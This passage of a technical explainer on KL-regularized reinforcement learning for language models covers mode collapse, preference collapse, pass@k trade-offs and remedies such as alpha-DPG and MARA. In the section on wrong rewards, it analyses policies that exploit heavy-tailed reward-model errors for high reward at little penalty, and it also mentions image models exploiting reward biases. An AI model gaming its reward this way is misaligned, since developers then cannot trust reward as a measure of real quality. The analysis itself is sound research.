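| Base model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tilted distribution for β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Filtered model | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Always option 2 | 1 | 1.51 | −0.51 | 0.85 |

At β = 1, the untrained base model has a higher J than the filtered model, even though the expert would reject half of the base model's recommendations. Filtering raises the average reward by 0.5 but raises the penalty by 0.69. The filtered model has the higher J when β is below about 0.72.

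Adding a constant to every score for one input changes Z_β but not the tilted distribution, so the unknown constant in a Bradley–Terry reward doesn't affect the target. The threshold of acceptability is part of that constant, so the target can't reflect the threshold.

### A reward that makes training equivalent to filtering

Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance probability, log P(accepted | x, y), and β = 1. Exponentiating the reward gives back the acceptance probability, so the tilted distribution is

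base(y | x) · P(accepted | x, y) / Z(x)

This is exactly the filtered model.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general as Bayesian inference of this kind. The base model is the prior, people's preferences are the evidence, and the target is the posterior. For other rewards, exp(r/β) replaces the acceptance probability.

The identity requires β = 1. Lowering β makes the filter stricter and moves the target away from the filtered model. At β = 1/2, the formula multiplies the base probability by the square of the acceptance probability, which is the chance that two independent judges would both accept the output. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is the chance that ten independent judges would all accept it. In the earlier example, where options 1 to 3 have acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, option 1's share rises from 33% at β = 1 to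 46% at β = 1/2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

A Bradley–Terry reward is not the logarithm of an acceptance probability either. The two cases from the previous section illustrate this if the base model gives the three candidates equal probability. All three were above the expert's threshold in case A and below it in case B.

| | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, case A | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
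| Filtered model, case B | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Bradley–Terry reward with β = 1, either case | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The Bradley–Terry target is close to the filtered model in case B but not in case A. The probability of acceptance is roughly proportional to the exponential of quality when acceptance is rare. When acceptance is common, further improvements in quality barely raise this probability but still raise the Bradley–Terry reward.

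### Yes-or-no rewards

With a reward of 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest, the average reward is the same for every policy that avoids unacceptable outputs, but the KL penalty is not. Let A be the base model's acceptance rate. For any policy q that produces only acceptable outputs,

J(q) = 1 − β log(1/A) − β · KL(q ‖ filtered)

The filtered model is the best of these policies for any positive β, but its lead shrinks as β does. The policy that always recommends option 2 scores 0.82β lower, which is 0.08 at β = 0.1 and 0.0008 at β = 0.001, and the two tie at β = 0. Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty when training models on long chains of reasoning.

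The tilted distribution does slightly better than the filtered model by allowing a few unacceptable outputs. It multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^(1/β), so its acceptance rate is

A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β))

In the running example, A is 0.5, so the acceptance rate is 73% at β = 1, about 90% at β = 0.45 and over 99% at β = 0.2. The acceptable options keep the same relative probabilities at every β. The distribution is about (0.18, 0.40, 0.32, 0.05, 0.05) at β = 0.45 and approaches (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) as β falls toward 0.

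Dymetman proves that the tilted distribution converges to the filtered model in forward KL. This KL is log(1/acceptance rate), which is 0.31 at β = 1 and 0.10 at β = 0.45. The reverse KL is infinite for every positive β, because the tilted distribution always gives unacceptable outputs some probability. Language models do too, so developers can't replace the tilted distribution with the filtered model in the usual reverse-KL objective.

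Dymetman suggests choosing an acceptance rate μ and calculating β from it:

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)

A target acceptance rate of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the base model's acceptance rate is 10%, and β = 0.45 if it is 50%. If a system uses β = 0.45 for all its cases, the target acceptance rate is 99% in cases where the base model's rate is 90%, but only 51% in cases where it is 10%.

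### Small differences between scores

A learned reward model rarely gives all acceptable outputs the same score. Suppose it scores the five options 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The expert would still accept any of the first three, so the filtered model is unchanged, but the tilted distribution now depends heavily on β.

| β | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Options 4 and 5 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
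| 1 | 15% | 29% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 38% | 31% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 19% | 16% | almost 0 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 1.4% | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| Filtered model | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0 |

The trained model stays near the filtered model only if β is small compared with the gap between acceptable and unacceptable outputs (0.7 here) and large compared with the differences among acceptable ones (at most 0.1). A value of 0.2 works fairly well. If the differences among acceptable outputs were as large as the gap, no value of β would work.

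A difference of 0.1 can also be due to chance. On the Bradley–Terry scale, it corresponds to option 1 beating option 2 in 52.5% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons of the pair, the standard error of the estimated difference would be about 0.2. At β = 0.02, sampling error could therefore determine which option receives nearly all the probability.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the general formula for two outputs:

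log[p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂)] = log[base(y₁)/base(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same base probability. Under the formula, options 1 and 2 are equally likely when β is 0.1/log(0.22/0.10), or about 0.13. Option 1, which has the higher reward, is more likely below that value, and option 2, which has the higher base probability, is more likely above it.

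Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising average reward creates the pressure to concentrate, and that the KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. The table is consistent with this. When acceptable outputs have exactly equal rewards, however, maximising average reward doesn't favour any of them over the others, so the target keeps the base model's proportions.

Those proportions may themselves be very uneven. If the base model produces one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, so does the target, and no value of β changes this. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they want all high-reward outputs to have high probability. By the standard of the filtered model, nothing has gone wrong. Their claim that the objective is "designed" to collapse therefore holds under both standards for unequal rewards with a small β, but only under their own for equal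 rewards. (Their remedy, a method called MARA, changes the rewards so that good outputs become equally likely in the target.)

In one experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters was trained to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs produced only one of the numbers by the end. In most runs this was 1, the number the base model produced more often. The target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that ends on one number has probably gone past its target, and a run that ends on 2 has certainly missed it. The results therefore reflect failures of training as well as the choice of target.

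### Reversing the penalty

Forward KL penalises a policy for missing outputs, so a natural remedy is to replace the usual penalty with β · KL(base ‖ policy). GX-Chen and colleagues show that, when the base model can produce at least one of the highest-scoring outputs, the target becomes

p(y) = β · base(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Probability now rises as the reward approaches Λ, instead of rising exponentially with r/β.

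The target under the reversed penalty can still be narrow. With the graded scores above and β = 0.02, Λ is about 0.902. Option 1 receives 91% of the probability, compared with 97% under the usual penalty. Options 2 and 3 receive about 4% each, and the unacceptable options about 1% together. In this example, the reversed penalty gives more probability to the neglected acceptable options, but also to the unacceptable ones. The published version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that both penalties tend to produce concentrated targets under common settings, such as a small β or equal rewards for correct answers.

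Forward KL's reputation for covering a whole distribution comes from a different problem, in which a model approximates a fixed target it cannot fully represent. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that adding a forward KL penalty to the reward does not, in general, make training equivalent to minimising forward KL to any fixed target. They also cite work suggesting that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, may have accidentally estimated the forward penalty when its developers intended the reverse one.

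### Preference collapse

A narrow target is a particular concern when people disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that a model should reproduce the proportions of people's preferences. If 51% of annotators prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, a policy that only maximises reward will always give the first. A KL penalty doesn't necessarily help much. Even if the base model gives the two replies equal probability, the tilted distribution gives the majority's reply a probability of 98% at β = 0.01.

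Xiao and colleagues concentrate on a second cause, the base model. At β = 1, the odds between two replies in the target are the reward model's odds multiplied by the base model's odds. Suppose the reward model's odds are 70 to 30 for the first reply, but the base model's are 99 to 1 for the second. The first reply then receives only 2.3% of the pair's total probability. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the base model's probability for one reply is close to zero and the reward hardly matters. This can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and it persists under a broad family of other penalties because the base model remains a factor in the target.

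To see how common the extreme case is, they sampled pairs of replies from two language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The base model's probability for one reply relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible. If each word has a probability of about one half, a reply ten words longer is about a thousand times less likely.

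This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it may seem. An opinion can be worded in millions of ways, so a base model could give one particular reply a tiny probability and still often express the same opinion.

### Matching preferences without the base model

Xiao and colleagues propose to remove the base model from the target. They ask which penalty or bonus R would make the best policy proportional to exp(r). For a fixed input, the objective is

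Σ π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))]

At the optimum, r + R + πR′ must be the same for every output. If π is proportional to exp(r), then r equals log π plus a constant, so

R + πR′ = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR. Integrating both sides gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ contribute the same amount to the objective for every policy, so we can ignore them. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy. *Preference matching* therefore means maximising reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

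The resulting target differs from the filtered model. With the yes-or-no reward from the running example, the target is the distribution the opening section got by exponentiating the scores, where a fifth of the recommendations are unacceptable. If the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance probability, the target is rescaled acceptance. If it is a Bradley–Terry reward, the target is π* with γ = 1 in *Beyond RLHF*.

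Removing the base model can give meaningless text much of the probability, because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless and their number can outweigh their low rewards. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices for each next word or word fragment, and very high values indicate unnatural text. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.2 without the base model and 5.5 after ordinary RLHF.

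The practical version therefore uses the base model again, to determine which replies get the entropy bonus. Replies with a base probability of at least α get it, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty. The target is proportional to exp(r) for the first group and to base · exp(r) for the second. With α = 0.15 in the running example, option 1 falls into the second group and its share drops to 3.5%, while options 2 and 3 get 35% each for the same reward. As defined, α applies to the probability of the whole reply, so it would also put long replies at a disadvantage.

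To test this version, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies and measured the KL divergence between the policy's preference within each pair and the reward model's. This version lowered the divergence from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But 1.57 is still a large mismatch, about the same as if the policy favoured one reply with 99% probability and the reward model gave that reply 20%.

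### When the reward is wrong

The KL penalty is also meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the policy's outputs similar to those the annotators judged. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail. The paper treats the learned reward as an output's true value plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct).

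A policy could copy the base model except in a fraction 10/t of cases, where it produces an output with reward above t. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The policy's KL divergence from the base model depends on how rarely the base model produces such outputs.

| Reward level t | Share of such outputs in the policy | KL if their base probability is 1/t² | KL if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
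| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, 1/t², the policy gets the same gain in average reward for a vanishing penalty. Nearly all its outputs are still the base model's, so their true value hardly changes. The policy could raise the average reward by any amount, still with almost no penalty, by making the share of high-reward outputs a larger multiple of 1/t. With this tail, Z_β is infinite for every β, so no tilted distribution exists.

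Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the best policy rises without limit as β falls if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of true value. They also note that an exploit that incurs almost no penalty is only one of many policies with a high J, so training might not find it.

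Rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed across tens of thousands of random or generated texts, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search then looked for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that the problem was absent from these models, but a light-tailed reward doesn't prove that its errors are light-tailed, and the larger model had only 7 billion parameters.

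An acceptance probability cannot exceed 1 and its logarithm cannot exceed 0, so neither reward can have the heavy upper tail that causes this failure. Ordinary errors can still do great damage when β is small. If a yes-or-no reward model wrongly accepts option 4, the target approaches (0.13, 0.29, 0.24, 0.33, 0) as β falls, and the expert would reject a third of the recommendations. If a graded reward model instead scores option 4 at 1.0, just above option 1's 0.9, the target at β = 0.02 puts 99.7% of its probability on option 4.

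## Why do trained models end on fewer outputs than the target contains?

With a yes-or-no reward and a small β, the target contains every acceptable output in the same proportions as the base model, yet trained models often produce only a few of them. There are three main explanations. The policy may be unable to represent the target, training may reinforce whichever outputs already succeed most often, and annotators may prefer familiar text. Unlike the first two, a preference for familiar text narrows the target itself.

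### A policy that cannot represent the target

Dymetman tests the effect of misspecification on the three-symbol strings from the opening section, where a checker accepts a string if its first and last symbols match. Each symbol has three possible values, so there are 27 strings, 9 of them acceptable. The base model produces an acceptable string about 35% of the time. The policy is a *bigram* model, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the previous symbol. Dymetman computes every probability and gradient exactly, so the results contain no sampling noise.

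| 1/β | Most common strings after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 5 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β falls, the acceptance rate rises to nearly 100%, but the policy doesn't approach the filtered model. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the share of probability we would have to move to turn one into the other. The base model is 0.65 from the filtered model because it puts 65% of its probability on unacceptable strings. The trained policy gets closer at moderate values of β but ends near 0.67, about as far away as the base model. A direct search found a bigram policy at a distance of only 0.37. Across eight random base models, the average distance was 0.70 for the trained policy (at 1/β = 50) and 0.36 for the best bigram policy found.

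Trained models end on fewer outputs than the target contains because, when β is small enough, a slight gain in acceptance outweighs a large loss of breadth in J, the average reward minus the KL penalty. In the running example, Dymetman compares two policies. The first nearly matches the filtered model but has an acceptance rate of 93%. The second is narrower, recommending option 3 in 88% of cases, and has an acceptance rate of 98%. J is higher for the second policy when β is below about 0.06.

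The bigram policy drops from nine strings to three because it is misspecified. Its last symbol depends only on the middle one. The policy can avoid every unacceptable string only if each middle symbol always leads to the same last symbol, and therefore follows only one first symbol. That leaves at most one acceptable string per middle symbol, or at most three in total.

Misspecification does not explain the further drop from three strings to one, although Dymetman presents the whole collapse as its effect. Among policies that produce only acceptable strings, J is highest for the one with the lowest reverse KL to the filtered model. The strings 000, 111 and 222 hold about 51% of the filtered model's probability, and 000 alone holds about 33%. A policy that produces all three in the same proportions as the filtered model therefore has a reverse KL of log(1/0.51), compared with log(1/0.33) for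 000 alone. The three-string policy has a higher J at every β, and a bigram model can represent it as closely as we like, so gradient training must have failed to find it.

Among the broader bigram policies, the one with the lowest forward KL produces acceptable strings only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. A developer who needs acceptable outputs may well be better off with the collapsed policy.

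### Likelier successes grow faster

Dymetman also trained a policy that could look back at both earlier symbols. This policy could represent the filtered model, but it still collapsed when trained from the base model with a small β. Starting instead from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the collapse depended on the path training took.

Sinha and colleagues derive one reason for this. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each output, and exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. The gradient of the average reward with respect to output i's score is p_i · a_i, where p_i is the output's probability and a_i is its *advantage*, here its reward minus the current average. Following the gradient in small steps changes the ratio between two outputs at the rate

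d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Each advantage has a probability in front of it because the policy learns from the outputs it samples, and it samples likely outputs more often. If outputs i and j both have a reward of 1 and the policy's success rate is s, both advantages are 1 − s, and the rate becomes

(p_i − p_j) · (1 − s)

The likelier output pulls ahead even though the reward treats the two equally. Applying this rule to the running example, with no KL penalty, gives these shares of the accepted recommendations:

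| Acceptance rate | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (base model) | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 11% | 57% | 32% |
| 99% | 4% | 79% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 94% | 5% |

The learning rate doesn't affect these figures as long as the steps are small. Sinha and colleagues describe the more likely output's lead as growing exponentially. This overstates the growth when rewards are equal, because the drift slows as the acceptance rate approaches 100%. Still, most of the variety disappears while training removes the last tenth of the errors.

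Collapse depends on the update rule, although they call it unavoidable under any optimisation algorithm. The *natural* policy gradient, which corrects for the way scores translate into probabilities, removes the factor p_i and would leave equally rewarded outputs in their original ratio. A KL penalty would oppose the drift, though only weakly when β is small. Real networks also share parameters between outputs, so their paths will be less regular than this one.

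In the same paper's experiment on a grid with four equally rewarded peaks, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one peak, even though training included a bonus for randomness.

### Successes too rare to sample

The derivation uses exact averages, but real training sees only a few samples per problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that this is how models lose rare solutions. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.)

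GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, there is nothing to compare and the problem contributes almost no gradient. When the base model solves a problem with probability w, a group of eight contains no success with probability (1 − w)⁸:

| Base model's success rate | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|
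| 0.2% | 98% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |

Updates on easier problems change parameters that all problems share, which can make the rare solution even rarer before training has reinforced it. With exact averages and a KL penalty, it would instead become more likely.

Zhou therefore expects the losses to fall mainly on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. The model should lose little on problems it usually solves, and it has hardly anything to forget on problems it almost never solves. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO on competition mathematics did lose solutions in this middle range. The theory is less conclusive because it assumes that training leaves the model giving either only correct answers or only incorrect ones, and Zhou doesn't claim that GRPO has to do this.

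### Annotators prefer familiar text

Collapse can also start with the labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators favour text that is familiar and predictable, as psychological research on fluency and repeated exposure would suggest. They model the learned reward as

r(y) = true quality(y) + α · log base(y)

using the base model's probability as a measure of familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

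p(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality(y)/β)

If several outputs have the same true quality, any positive α favours the ones the base model produced most often, and a smaller β strengthens the effect. With α = 0.57 in the running example, option 2's share of the accepted recommendations would rise from 44% to 50% at β = 1 and to 79% at β = 0.1.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more familiar response more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the difference in familiarity went from one standard deviation below its average to one above, the predicted chance of a higher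 helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

This is good evidence that ratings correlate with familiarity, but weaker evidence of bias, because equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness or relevance. If clearer writing is also more predictable, part of α reflects real quality rather than bias.

The size of the effect on a trained model is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity as the average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment), but the target formula uses the probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole response. The exponent on the base model would then be only 1.03 at β = 0.1, but 3.9 at β = 0.001. Familiarity alone would therefore narrow long responses much less than short ones, unless β is very small.

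In four further datasets, the base models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. In one of these datasets, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preference labels. AI judges also seem to favour responses they find more likely. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that language models used as judges favoured responses from their own model family, and that these responses were also more predictable to them, with about twice the probability per token. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family preference by 61%, although the paper does not determine whether predictability causes the preference.

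### Success over many attempts

The usual measure of lost solutions is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing perhaps 256 answers per problem and calculating what share of all possible sets of k of those answers contain a correct one.

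Yue and colleagues drew attention to this reversal in 2025. According to Zhou, they found that training against an automatic checker could raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k, across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, say the reversal is frequent and blame both the reverse KL penalty, which they argue narrows the policy, and training with no penalty at all.

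Training doesn't always lead to a reversal. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested factual recall and found that models trained with reinforcement learning did clearly better than their predecessors when given up to 64 attempts. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. This suggests that training mostly made known facts easier to retrieve.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared 15 training recipes on logical tasks, and the results varied with the type of reasoning. On deductive tasks, every recipe beat the starting model at every number of attempts up to 128. On inductive tasks, the starting model had nearly caught up by 128 attempts. On analogies, the starting model's success rate rose from about 10% with one attempt to 65% with 128, while almost all the trained models stayed near 85% however many attempts they had. The paper treats this flat curve as a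 sign of mode collapse, since extra attempts added almost nothing. But these trained models solved more analogies than the starting model did with 128 attempts, so a model can become repetitive and still solve more problems.

Some studies find that reinforcement learning widens coverage. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pre-training checkpoints, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The loss of coverage may therefore depend on the training that precedes reinforcement learning.

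*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separately tracked the problems that a model gained and lost the ability to solve during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. The losses continued after that, so longer training lowered pass@256 overall. Updating only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updating on problems with higher success rates could lower it.

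Results at large k can understate or overstate what a model can solve. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve a "newly solvable" problem. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many attempts can also produce a correct answer by accident when there are few possible answers. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing succeeds at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

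### Sameness in open-ended answers

Pass@k doesn't measure variety among acceptable outputs, which matters more for poems and jokes. Zhang and colleagues measured this variety in poems from successive versions of Tulu, an open 70-billion-parameter model. They scored it as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between poems written for the same prompt.

| Stage | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
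| Base model | 45.4% |
| After supervised training on examples | 20.8% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 10.8% |

Preference training halved the remaining diversity, but about 70% of the total loss came earlier, during supervised training. Annotators' preferences between responses can't explain that earlier loss. Some of the base model's variety may also have been incoherence, which the diversity score doesn't distinguish from useful variety.

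Training had not erased all of the variety missing from the model's outputs. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model for several poems and a probability for each, diversity stayed at around 30% after every training stage.

Other models lose diversity at other stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised training preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, all the answers had the same meaning. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

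*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the training stage that reduces diversity the most varies between model families. It adds that models don't always collapse, and that some produce more varied outputs than the data they should match.

Models' outputs are easiest to compare with the target on simple choices, where the target is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should be equally likely. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap in scores made one option over a million times as likely as another. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied outputs, would hardly help with a gap that large.

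Image generators can collapse too. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues) describes models that score well on automated measures of human preference but produce images in a single style, or nearly all overexposed. The paper attributes this to training that exploits the reward model's biases. If this is right, the cause resembles familiarity bias in text, since an irrelevant feature decides between images that people might find equally good.

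### When concentration is harmless

Concentration does little harm when a second, different output would add nothing. If a problem has one correct answer and the base model usually produces it, raising that answer's probability improves the model. Zhou makes this point about easy problems, and it probably also applies to much of TruthfulQA, where agreement between samples is a fault only if the shared answer is wrong.

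Losing outputs matters when someone searches through many samples, as in mathematics or drug discovery, and when many people use the same model for stories or ideas. It also matters when a policy should adapt to different users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) trained a policy with GRPO to ask users questions and learn how they liked things explained. On one medical task, the policy asked eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order.

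## Which training methods keep more of the acceptable outputs?

With a yes-or-no reward, ordinary training gives every acceptable output the same score, however common it is. The methods in this section give extra weight to rare acceptable outputs by changing the divergence, the reward, the gradient or the comparison within a group of samples. They don't all have the same target.

### Starting from an explicit target

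*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) sets requirements on the model's whole distribution. A requirement can apply to every output ("all texts are about sports") or to the outputs collectively ("half of them mention a female character"). The target distribution meets every requirement while staying as close as possible to the base model. If the only requirement is that every output be acceptable, the target is the filtered model. If developers in the running example also require half of all recommendations to be option 1, the target becomes (0.5, 0.275, 0.225, 0, 0), and options 2 and 3 keep their original ratio.

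Their training algorithm, a *distributional policy gradient*, works as follows when the target is the filtered model:

1. Draw an output y from a proposal distribution q, which is the base model at first.
2. Compute P(y), which is base(y) if y is acceptable and 0 otherwise.
3. Move the policy's parameters in the direction P(y)/q(y) · ∇log π(y).
4. From time to time, replace q with the current policy if the policy has a lower forward KL from the target.

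Dividing by q(y) corrects for how often q produces each output, so the average step reduces forward KL from the target to the policy.

A simpler method is to sample from the base model once, discard the rejected outputs and train on the rest with supervised learning. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this also minimises forward KL to the filtered model. But the policy can overfit to the fixed set of samples, and on hard problems the base model produces few acceptable outputs to train on.

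### Changing the divergence

Forward KL works with the filtered model as the target because it averages over the target's outputs, and a language model gives each of them positive probability. Reverse KL is infinite because the language model also gives some probability to unacceptable outputs, which have zero probability under the target.

Kruszewski and colleagues' method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL (α = 0) towards reverse KL (α = 1). With p as the filtered model, each sampled output gets the reward

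(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

The method caps this reward at 10 and subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. Suppose a policy has drifted to (0.02, 0.78, 0.18, 0.01, 0.01) in the running example. Before that subtraction, the rewards are:

| α | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Options 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.44 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | −0.25 | 0.41 | −1 |
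| 0.999 | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.001 | −1 |

At α = 0, the neglected option 1 gets a large reward, and the overused option 2 gets a negative reward even though the expert would accept it. At α = 0.999, the three acceptable options get almost the same reward, so training behaves much like ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Kruszewski and colleagues compared training methods on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. Each method started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, used about 10,000 problems for training, and was tested on the same 200 problems.

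| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% |

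With α = 0.25, the model solved 15 more problems within 256 attempts than with GRPO, but its single-attempt accuracy was 8 points lower. This is good evidence that α controls a trade-off between breadth and accuracy. The evidence that α-DPG beats simpler remedies is weaker. It solved three more problems than GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.1, and the bonus for unlikely proofs did about as well as α = 0.9. The results also vary between neighbouring settings. The model solved nine fewer problems at α = 0.97 than at 0.96, then four more at 0.98 than at 0.97.

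α-DPG needs the base model's probability for each output and an estimate of Z, the base model's acceptance rate. Four samples per problem gave a good enough estimate of Z in this experiment, as using 128 brought no clear improvement. Without the cap on rewards, training was unstable at α of 0.5 or below. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one model.

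It is also unclear why α matters. If the policy can represent the filtered model, every α has the same ideal solution. If it can't, changing α could change which policy is best. Changing α could also change the path training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training, which they had not done.

Li and colleagues' *The Choice of Divergence* instead changes the penalty for moving away from the initial model, using forward KL or a similar divergence. The paper reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. This method differs from minimising forward KL to the filtered model because reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the target.

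### Changing the reward

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* keeps the usual penalty and adjusts the rewards. Its method, MARA, first picks a threshold τ for a good output. In each batch of samples, it finds the good output z that the base model is most likely to produce. Every good output y then gets the reward

r′(y) = r(z) + β · log[base(z)/base(y)]

Rewards below the threshold stay the same. In the formula for the tilted distribution, base(y) now cancels:

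base(y) · exp(r′(y)/β) = base(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

The right side is the same for every good output, so the target gives them all equal probability. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the ordinary target at β = 0.02 gave 97% of the probability to option 1. With a threshold of 0.5, MARA changes the first three scores to about 0.816, 0.800 and 0.804, and each of those three options then has a target probability of one third.

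This adjustment ignores quality differences above the threshold τ, so its usefulness depends on where developers set τ. Like rescaled acceptance, it also depends on how they count outputs.

When the task was to produce 1 or 2, almost all the ordinary runs collapsed, but many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The results on open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on user prompts and scored its answers with a second reward model not used in training.

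| Method | Second reward model's score | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

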